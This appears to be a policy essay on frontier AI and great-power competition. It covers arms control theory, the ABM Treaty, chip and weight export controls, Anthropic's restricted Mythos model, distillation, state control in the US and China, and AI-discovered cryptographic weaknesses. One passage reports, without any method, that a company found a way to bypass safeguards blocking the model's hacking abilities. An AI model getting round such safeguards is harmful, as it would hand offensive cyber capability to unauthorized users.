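# Frontier AI as a strategic asset: arms control, strategic stability and confidence-building between major powers

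## Arms control, deterrence and strategic stability

Arms control, deterrence and strategic stability are ideas from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union were within range of each other's nuclear missiles. Governments and researchers now ask whether the same tools can apply to the most capable AI models, which are software that private companies build and sell. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, broadly agree that traditional arms control is poorly suited to advanced AI. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, also think that current arms control is unprepared for AI, but they start from the nuclear record because it holds the most evidence of hostile superpowers making agreements that each could verify.

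### The models and who has them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and it can lose that status within months. Weights are the learned numbers in a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI, measured in chips or arithmetic operations. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and gives customers access only through its own interface.

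American companies lead Chinese ones by a matter of months. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many test results into a single score and uses it to measure how far Chinese models trail American ones. In its data, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model released in December 2025, scored 144.6, slightly below the 144.9 that OpenAI's small o4-mini model had scored in April. By November, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154.

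Estimates from 2026 vary with what the testers measured. After tests in April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek's next major model, V4 Pro, about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated as the end of the gap. Kimi K3 beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in tests of front-end coding, the programming of what a website's visitors see. It also placed above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a broader ranking of text answers. These results are better evidence of a short lag than of no lag, because the first covers only one kind of task and the second is a win over a model that Anthropic had just replaced.

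Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models' hacking ability. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), it found two Chinese open-weight models comparable to closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months. AISI then tested a later Moonshot model and concluded in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the gap had broadly held. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's figure compares open models with closed ones, so it reflects the gap between China and the United States only indirectly.

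The gap is smaller still in Chinese accounts. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, quotes Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, who puts it at two to three months. The article also cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models perform about 3 percent below their American rivals, compared with 15 percent earlier in the year. Such percentages are hard to use. Stanford University's figure for March 2026, given in the same article, was already 2.7 percent, so the two groups of analysts cannot have used the same scale, and neither figure can be converted into time.

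Independent tests in 2026 suggest that Chinese models lag American ones by roughly four to eight months, though the tests cover only models that outsiders can use. The lag may soon grow. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported in late November that the Chinese company Z.AI had fallen behind schedule with its next flagship, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs to gain much of its ability. Since November 19, a US rule has also restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centers. If the Chinese company Moonshot loses that access entirely, it expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more. These details come from unnamed people familiar with the companies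 and concern schedules. No one has yet measured a wider gap.

### Arms control as cooperation between enemies

*Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin, two founders of the field, set out the standard conception of arms control. It covers any military cooperation that serves potential enemies' shared interests in avoiding a war that neither has chosen, spending less on the competition and running fewer risks in it, and limiting the violence if war comes anyway. This is wider than the everyday meaning of a treaty that cuts weapons. Because of these shared interests, the book describes the military relationship between potential enemies as "not one of pure conflict and opposition", in a passage reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009).

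The book drew on essays that other scholars had published in the preceding months (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), and it broke with plans for disarmament such as the American Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put atomic energy under international control. Schelling's *The Future of Arms Control* (1961), an article for specialists in operations research, describes arms control as an extension of traditional strategy toward collaboration with a potential enemy, which need not reduce the number of weapons. A government that makes its missiles harder to destroy may do more for arms control, in this sense, than one that scraps a few of them. The concept also includes communication, such as the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, and restraint that one side practices without a signed agreement, hoping the other will notice and do the same.

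All of this depends on the premise, which Schelling put in terms of game theory, that war is not a zero-sum game. In a zero-sum game, one player's loss is the other's gain, so the players have nothing to negotiate. Two nuclear powers can both lose, so some outcomes are better for both than others. The premise can fail, since a government that expects to win outright and be safe afterward has little reason to cooperate. Much of the argument over AI arms control is about whether any government could reasonably expect AI to give it such a victory.

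Negotiators can use limits, confidence-building measures and verification, which are easily confused. A limit caps or forbids something, such as a number of launchers or a type of test. A confidence-building measure makes states less likely to misread each other, for example through advance notice of a missile launch, without restricting their capabilities. Fujimoto and Benz similarly describe such measures as lowering risk through transparency and cooperation, without agreed reductions. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, whether from a distance by satellite or on the ground, as when American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. Without verification, the parties to a limit have to trust each other to comply. Confidence-building measures usually need less checking,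 because a state gains less by breaking one, and rivals can often agree on them earlier than on limits.

### Stability and deterrence

Arms control tries to protect strategic stability, which combines crisis stability, where no leader, even a frightened one, can gain by striking first, with arms-race stability, where no government can gain by building up its forces faster than its rival. A single weapon can damage both. After engineers learned in the 1960s to put several warheads on one missile, one missile could destroy several of the enemy's in their silos, which gave an advantage to whoever fired first. Multiple warheads also gave each side a cheap way to multiply its arsenal, which the other side then had to match.

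Karl Mueller, a contributor to Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability also depends on what decision-makers think a technology can do. A leader who fears that a rival will soon be able to disarm their country may attack to prevent it, even if engineers know that the rival could not do so.

Deterrence means discouraging an act by changing what the other side expects to get from it. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm that outweighs the gains, even if the act succeeds. Mueller applies the distinction to attacks on a country's AI projects. Denial would mean hardening data centers, hiding them, and preparing to recover quickly. Punishment would mean threatening to retaliate, which works only if the attacker believes the threat and expects the victim to learn who was responsible. Sabotage and cyberattacks can stay covert, which weakens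 punishment much more than denial, because defenses can work without identifying the attacker. Mueller adds reassurance as a third approach, in which a state can offer a rival openness or a share in the technology so that leaving things as they are looks better than attacking.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 combined these ideas. An anti-ballistic missile intercepts and destroys incoming warheads, which makes it an instrument of denial. Building such missiles seems blameless, and when American leaders proposed limiting them at a 1967 summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, replied that defense was moral and attack was not.

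A hypothetical example shows the American worry. Suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and a surprise attack would destroy nine-tenths of the victim's, leaving it 100 to fire back. Without defenses, all 100 would arrive, which is enough to ruin any country, so neither leader attacks. Now suppose each country has interceptors that can stop 100 warheads. Against a full first strike, they would reduce the number arriving from 1,000 to 900, which hardly helps. But a country that struck first would face only 100 warheads in reply, and its interceptors could stop them all. The interceptors therefore help the attacker far more than the side that waits, and in a crisis each leader knows that the other can work this out.

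The interceptors also encourage an arms race. To get 100 warheads past one side's 100 interceptors after a surprise attack, the other side needs 200 to survive. If only one in ten survives, it needs an arsenal of 2,000, which is 1,000 more than it would need without the interceptors. It could instead protect the warheads it has, for instance by moving them to submarines, where an attacker cannot find them. If one in five then survives, the original 1,000 are enough.

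This reasoning alone would probably not have produced a treaty. Neither country could defend against a large attack, because decoys and multiple warheads could overwhelm any system engineers knew how to build. Soviet leaders feared that American technology would pull ahead, while the planned American system had survived a 1969 Senate vote by the narrowest possible margin. Each government was therefore giving up an expensive defense that might never work, in exchange for the same concession from the other.

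President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in Moscow in May 1972. Each country promised not to build a missile defense of its whole territory. Each could keep two sites with at most 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The treaty also banned developing, testing and deploying defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers. Both populations remained exposed to retaliation, and each government gave up most of its deterrence by denial so that deterrence by punishment would stay reliable on both sides. The Soviet Union kept a site around Moscow. The United States finished one in North Dakota in 1975 and shut it down within months.

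Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each used satellites to check the other's compliance and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. A standing commission met to discuss doubts. Satellites suited this treaty because a nationwide missile defense needs huge radars, which take years to build and can be photographed from space. In 1983, American satellites found such a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. They had detected the violation long before the radar could be useful, but the Soviet government denied it for years. It admitted the violation in 1989, after six years of argument, and dismantled the radar.

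The treaty slowed the arms race less than its supporters had hoped. The accompanying agreement on offensive weapons froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry, so both countries added thousands of warheads over the following years.

In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice required to withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He argued that the danger now came from terrorists and hostile smaller states, and that the treaty prevented the United States from developing a defense against them. The withdrawal took effect on June 13, 2002. A day later Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 agreement that had never entered into force and would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles.

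The arms race that many critics had predicted did not follow at once. Weeks before the withdrawal took effect, the two presidents had agreed to cut their deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each, and the New START treaty of 2010 lowered the ceiling to 1,550. The United States eventually deployed 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, far too few to blunt a Russian retaliation. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented new weapons designed to get around missile defenses, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a hypersonic gliding warhead, which he called an answer to the American withdrawal. Putin had reasons to say so, and Soviet engineers had already worked on gliding warheads in the 1980s, long before the withdrawal. Even so, the choice of weapons makes sense only if Russia worried about defenses the United States might build later, since the existing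 ones posed little threat. New START expired in February 2026, as Fujimoto and Benz note.

### How AI differs from warheads

Frontier models differ from warheads in ways that affect every tool described so far. A single model can draft contracts, write software and look for weaknesses in a power company's network, whereas a warhead has one purpose. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, note that civilian and military uses of AI are deeply integrated and often identical in function. Frontier models are also built by companies that compete for customers, while governments built the bomb and owned it from the start. A warhead contains rare material produced in large plants, but a model's weights are a computer file. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of compute, but copying one costs almost nothing, and as AISI observes, nobody can recall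 a model after its developer has published the weights. AI also changes faster than nuclear weapons did, and Fujimoto and Benz, citing Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, warn that the technology may have changed by the time negotiators finish. The ABM Treaty took five years to get from Glassboro to a signature. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4, of March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train and scored 126 on the organization's index. Less than three years later, in November 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 after training with about a fifth as many operations.

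## How governments are taking control of frontier models

Private companies build frontier models, so American and Chinese officials have had to add state control to an existing industry. They can do much of this without taking ownership. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats nationalization as the most extreme of a range of options and gives more weight to who holds a model, who may release it, who may use it and who has the final say. Officials can intervene through the chips, the model's weights, its release, the copying of its outputs or the company itself. American law gives American officials far firmer control over chips than over the rest.

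### Chips

AI chips have to be manufactured and shipped, so a government can stop them before they reach a buyer. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods and technologies need an export license, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Since October 2022, BIS has required licenses to send advanced AI chips to China, including chips that foreign factories make with American technology. The department relaxed this policy in January 2026, when it began to consider Chinese orders for somewhat older chips, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case.

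Export controls left a gap because a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could rent time on them in Malaysia or Thailand and train its models over the internet. According to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), restricted chips worth billions of dollars went to data centers that Chinese AI companies used, and the Commerce Department also faced reports that it had ignored chip smuggling into China. McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reported that Megaspeed, a Singapore company and Nvidia partner, had come under suspicion.

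BIS acted to restrict the rental of computing power on November 16, 2026, as President Donald Trump set out for a summit in Shenzhen. The new rule took effect on November 19, the day he was due to meet President Xi Jinping there. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Compute counts as significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

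Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations per second, which rates it at about 16,000 units, so the threshold corresponds to about 750 H100s. An H100 is half as fast in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40 percent of that speed, 750 of them would need more than five months to match the compute that Epoch AI estimates was used to train Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot's November 2025 model. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough compute abroad to serve customers or train smaller models, but hardly enough to keep up with the frontier.

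The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the department saw a high risk of diversion to China. It exempts buyers with American headquarters and systems that online retailers and social media companies use.

The license requirement still has gaps. It depends on what an exporter knows about the final customer. Compute at separate sites counts toward the threshold only if the sites work together as one system. A Chinese company could therefore rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centers, though it would struggle to train a single large model that way. Data centers that already exceed the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license.

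BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. That is unusual for a regulation in BIS's own field, and it suggests that the White House no longer leaves chip policy to the trade officials who administer it. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's Republican chair, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule as protecting "America's lead in the AI race". The Chinese foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and promised countermeasures, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026).

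### Weights

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which combined worldwide licensing of advanced chips with the first American export control on model weights. The control covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, about five times Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4. Developers would have needed a license to send such weights abroad, with exceptions for companies from close allies. Open-weight models were exempt because a license could do little to contain them.

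In May 2025, before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. The November 2026 regulation that tightened the chip controls then deleted the export category for weights, as Morrison Foerster notes.

No general control has taken its place. Companies protect their weights with their own security, and prosecutors can charge anyone who steals them. BIS can also write to a single company to require a license for a particular export. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, such a letter would have a fairly firm legal basis if it concerned weights, because handing them over probably counts as releasing the technology itself. But a letter could not undo a theft, and no general American rule prevents a company from publishing its weights.

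### Claude Mythos and the June 2026 executive order

Since April 2026 the US government has paid more attention to what finished models can do. That month Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds weaknesses in software and works out how to exploit them. By early June it had found thousands, according to Anthropic (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Although no law required it to, Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave access to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. By June the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American networks and spies on foreign ones, was reportedly using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks (The Cairo Review). A company's decision about how to release its product thus helped determine who could defend themselves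 and who could attack.

Trump was due to sign an executive order on frontier models on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the version he signed on June 2 as narrower.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask whether a model they are still building qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with officials. Taking part is voluntary, and officials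 may not use these provisions to create a mandatory license for new models.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that because the threshold is classified, officials can widen or narrow their reviews without telling the public. Another firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), described the framework as voluntary but with mandatory implications, and later reporting supports this reading. The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access and constant consultation before major launches. In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. It compared the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". VandeHei did not name the models or explain what would have happened to a company that refused, so it is hard to tell how much of this pressure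 officials could enforce.

The order covers only hacking and provides no tests of whether models can help with biological weapons or carry out AI research with little human work. Since April 2024, however, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency and national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting to see whether they could help nuclear proliferators, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

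The Asia Society's analysis describes a gap between expertise and authority. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, knows the most about testing frontier models, but it depends on voluntary agreements and cannot block a release. In June, officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations while agencies put the order into effect. The NSA has more influence, but it specializes in espionage and network defense and has less experience judging how models behave in other fields.

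### Access as an export

The order's ban on mandatory licensing only stops officials from citing the order as authority to require licenses. They keep whatever powers they have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those laws ten days after Trump signed the order.

On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, its version for the general public. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that an American company had warned officials about a way to bypass the safeguards blocking access to the underlying hacking abilities. Public reports identified the company as Amazon's cloud division. Anthropic said the problem was limited. The letter covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's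 own foreign employees. eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* reported that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not sort users by nationality in real time.

On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained restricted for the time being. The same day, another developer announced that it would release its new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request, and that it had given officials the partners' names.

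Whether the Commerce Department had the power to do this depends on what counts as an export. Someone who uses Fable over the internet gets answers but never the weights or source code. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in the cloud is not an export, and companies still rely on those opinions. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau lacked it. The letter cited a regulation about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

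The government could argue that the risk of distillation makes access equivalent to release. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this unconvincing because the regulations don't treat finished programs that way. Skilled engineers can, with effort, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet sharing one with a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as a release. The November chip rule avoids this problem because it regulates the shipment of hardware to a data center, which is plainly an export, and affects the Chinese renter only through that shipment.

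### Distillation

A developer that sells access to a closed model also exposes it to distillation, in which rivals train their own model on its answers. They can collect these answers by opening many accounts and sending large numbers of questions. Distillation does not require stealing the weights, and it takes less compute than developing the same abilities independently.

In an April 2026 memo, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy accused Chinese actors of distilling American models on an industrial scale. It promised companies information about such campaigns and help in coordinating their defenses. The office advises the president and cannot punish anyone, so stopping distillation falls mainly to the companies. They can close suspicious accounts, limit the number of questions and hide the reasoning steps that make answers useful for training, but each of these measures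 can also inconvenience honest customers.

The evidence on whether defenses against distillation work is mixed. Anthropic has repeatedly accused DeepSeek and other foreign developers of systematically querying its models, and the delays at Z.AI in November suggest that better defenses have an effect. But nobody outside the companies can easily tell how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from distillation and how much from its developers' own research. A government that overestimates the contribution of distillation will also overestimate the effect of stopping it.

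### The power to compel

Licenses can only restrict what a company does, but the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president require companies to accept government contracts needed for national defense and fill them before other orders. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the act less forcefully, requiring developers to report safety test results and the location of large computing clusters. Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

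Early in 2026, the Pentagon reportedly threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. The company had supplied its Claude models for classified work on condition that the military would not use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to be able to use them for any lawful purpose. It also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers the military cannot trust. The act clearly lets officials require a company to give the Pentagon priority for a product it already sells. It is unsettled whether they can also order the company to change the product, for instance by removing safeguards.

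Seizing a company would be even harder. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not take over steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress, and the Constitution requires compensation for property the government takes. Laboratories also depend on researchers who can resign. The Cairo Review therefore expects the United States to treat its AI companies increasingly like defense contractors, which remain privately owned but work under security clearances and give the government priority in a crisis. It cites Trump's interest in public stakes in the leading companies and a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that mentions possible nationalization in connection with superintelligence. It expects seizure to become a serious option only after a shock such as a catastrophic cyberattack or a Chinese breakthrough.

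In October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. His administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean advanced AI in general. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden role in testing models was almost certainly part of the reason Trump chose him. The appointment gives intelligence officials a larger role in a field the Commerce Department had mostly handled.

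### Control in China

Chinese officials already have more power over private companies, so they have less reason to seize one. They can require companies to register models, review their cybersecurity and data handling, direct government purchases toward them and decide who gets time on state-supported computing clusters. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering". It argues that Beijing fears damaging the competition and research culture that produced China's best models, and cites policy documents that call for better pay, freer movement between companies and institutes, and support for private firms.

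China also controls technology exports and screens foreign investment. The Ministry of Commerce keeps a list of technologies whose export it restricts or forbids. In 2020 it added the kind of recommendation algorithm that TikTok uses, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of the app's American business. An office at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, reviews foreign investments for risks to national security.

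Chinese officials used these powers against Manus, a start-up whose Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore. After the American company Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy it for more than $2 billion, the Ministry of Commerce began investigating whether the deal complied with China's rules on technology exports and overseas investment. In April 2026 the investment office prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to unwind it. Chinese founders who move a company abroad therefore cannot assume they have left Beijing's jurisdiction. The United States claims similar reach by applying its chip rules to Chinese companies that use data centers in third countries.

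Control over people is less formal. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travel to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. Chinese law also lets the authorities stop citizens from leaving if they consider the trip a threat to national security. Such measures keep knowledge in the country, but they may discourage talented Chinese researchers abroad from returning.

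Beijing has so far favored releasing model weights. Its "AI Plus" policy aims to spread AI through industry, public services and science, and the agency that supervises state-owned companies has told them to strengthen open-source collaboration. Open weights attract foreign users to Chinese technology and let Chinese companies build on one another's work, but they also weaken the state's control over how models are used. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public has to register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, but a foreigner who has downloaded the weights can run them without permission. This matters more as Chinese models become better at hacking, because criminals could also use them against Chinese networks. China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests that large Chinese platforms are especially exposed because their developers built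 them to give the government access for surveillance.

Authority over AI is as scattered in Beijing as in Washington. The internet regulator approves services, the industry ministry promotes the sector, the planning agency directs investment, and the security ministries and the military also claim authority. According to the Asia Society, China still has no body with clear power to judge the risks of frontier models. Its nearest equivalent to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of technical institutes with expertise but little authority. In any talks between the two governments, neither would have an obvious counterpart for the other's testers.

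China Books Review argues that China is more likely than the United States to nationalize its laboratories, which would concentrate talent but destroy the relatively free market behind their progress. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing is further from formal nationalization than many Americans assume. Its reasoning is more persuasive, because a government that can already direct a company gains little from owning it. It lists conditions that could change this, including a crisis over Taiwan or an American breakthrough while China still relied on companies that resisted government guidance. Even then, it expects officials to start with tighter licensing and mandatory government access.

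### A discovery as a state secret

In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Three days earlier, the NSA, the federal cybersecurity agency and the White House cyber office had announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to newer encryption, Matishak and Martin (2026) reported for The Record.

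Much of internet security relies on mathematical problems that are easy to create but hard to solve. A computer can multiply two very large prime numbers almost instantly, but with the best published methods no ordinary computer could recover them from the product in any useful time. Anyone with a shortcut could read encrypted messages or forge digital signatures. The companies have not disclosed which kinds of cryptography are affected, but they have ruled out the US government's new quantum-resistant standards, which use different mathematics.

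This kind of shortcut is harder to guard than a model. Frontier weights fill large files and need many expensive chips to run, whereas a mathematical method may fit on a few pages, and a thief can use it without the model that found it. Using it might still take a lot of compute. VandeHei reported that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. Even a hint helps a rival, because it shows where to look and that the search is worth the money. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. They restricted access to the findings inside their own companies and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, so secrecy now affects which questions the models will answer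 for customers.

American law has no obvious category for such a secret. Officials can normally classify information only if the government produced it, owns it or controls it. The main exception is the Atomic Energy Act, which makes information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. No comparable law covers mathematics, so the secrecy of December 2026 appears to rest mainly on cooperation. Such cooperation has worked before. In the 1970s researchers at IBM discovered a powerful way of attacking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and kept it quiet after discussions with the NSA. Academic researchers found it independently and published it around 1990.

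VandeHei reported that government officials, partly for fear of Chinese theft, asked the laboratories to pause this cryptography research, and that it was unclear whether all the laboratories did. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA wanted further research confined to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. On December 8 the NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), but it did not say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). The denial is compatible with the reported request, because an agency can ask for a pause in one field of research without wanting to slow AI as a whole.

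The companies oppose slowing legitimate research. Their statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing it will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies' own experience supports her argument, since two laboratories with comparable models separately found weaknesses within months. If Chinese developers trail by four to eight months, one of them may soon be able to do the same. Secrecy can still give defenders time. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. Many hospitals, banks and local governments will take longer, and new encryption cannot protect messages that spies have already recorded.

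Disclosing weaknesses to the government early also has a strategic effect. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so other governments have to consider that it could exploit the weaknesses before everyone has repaired them. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported on December 3 that experts had found no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Foreign intelligence services would find it hard to rely on this finding, because the companies and the NSA hold the evidence that would confirm or refute it.

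### The case for wide adoption

Critics of state control note that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the countries that spread such technologies through the whole economy benefit most from them, whoever invents them first. He attributes the United States' overtaking of Britain in the late nineteenth century largely to its training many more ordinary engineers to use new machinery. If AI follows this pattern, a country gains more from having millions of competent users than from keeping the best model to itself, and controls that slow adoption or drive away foreign customers weaken the country that imposes them.

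Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued that chips are unlike atomic bombs because they are used for video games, logistics and medical imaging, and because he recommends them to his family. Nvidia had a commercial interest in this argument, but the uses he listed are real.

Critics' best example is the withdrawal of Fable 5, which customers around the world lost overnight because of a confidential letter. The Cairo Review and the Asia Society both expect such interventions to make Chinese open-weight models more attractive abroad, since Washington cannot switch off a model that runs on a customer's own computers. Their argument rests on incentives, and neither publication measures how many customers have changed supplier.

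Defenders of control can reply that few uses of AI need restricting. A company that wants help with accounting or medical records does not need a model that can break into networks, and a 30-day review does it little harm. Selective release can even speed up useful adoption, as when Anthropic gave Mythos first to the organizations that maintain critical software. This reply answers the objection to narrow measures, but it does not justify the June 12 letter, which took away ordinary uses along with dangerous ones because the company had no way to separate foreign users from American ones.

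How much protection government control provides also depends on how long rivals take to match the controlled model. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic's founder expected Chinese and open-source developers to match Mythos within six to twelve months, according to China Books Review. Britain's AISI has since judged a Moonshot model comparable to Mythos 5, so the forecast, if anything, overestimated the delay. A lead of a few months is valuable if defenders use it to repair software and replace old encryption, but worth much less if the government merely hopes to stay ahead. China Books Review also proposes using the lead to negotiate a bargain in which Anthropic's engineers would test the software of selected Chinese companies for weaknesses, under strict limits, in return for Chinese restraint. The Cairo Review considers any such sharing politically impossible in Washington.

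Government control of frontier models can also alarm rival powers. The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts take Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and its engineers' presence at the NSA, as proof that American laboratories serve the state. American analysts often draw the same conclusion about Chinese laboratories from Chinese state steering. Each government then has a reason to tighten its own control, even if the other acted mainly to prevent accidents or crime.

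## How frontier AI could upset the balance between nuclear powers

Nuclear powers deter each other as long as each expects enough of its weapons to survive a surprise attack and destroy the attacker's cities. Specialists call this ability a secure second strike. Better AI could weaken it by helping one country find the other's weapons, block the orders to launch them or shoot down those that survive. These dangers depend mostly on physics and engineering, and the technical evidence is fairly reassuring for countries with large, well-hidden forces. AI could also leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, or persuade them that a rival's lead will soon be permanent. These last two dangers depend more on what leaders believe, and there is less evidence about them.

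### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

The nuclear weapons hardest to find are on submarines. Seawater absorbs light and most radio waves within a short distance, so navies search mainly by sound. With passive sonar, they listen through underwater microphones and use software to try to separate the hum of a submarine's machinery from the noise of waves, animals and merchant ships. A quiet submarine may be no louder than the sea around it, so machine learning helps because it can pick out faint patterns in many hours of recordings.

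In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) compares AI processing of passive sonar with quantum sensors, satellites and other advances in acoustics. Sanchez finds that only the AI processing offers a real improvement in detection, and that the improvement is gradual. Sanchez concludes that none of these technologies is a meaningful near-term threat to missile submarines that could survive an attack today.

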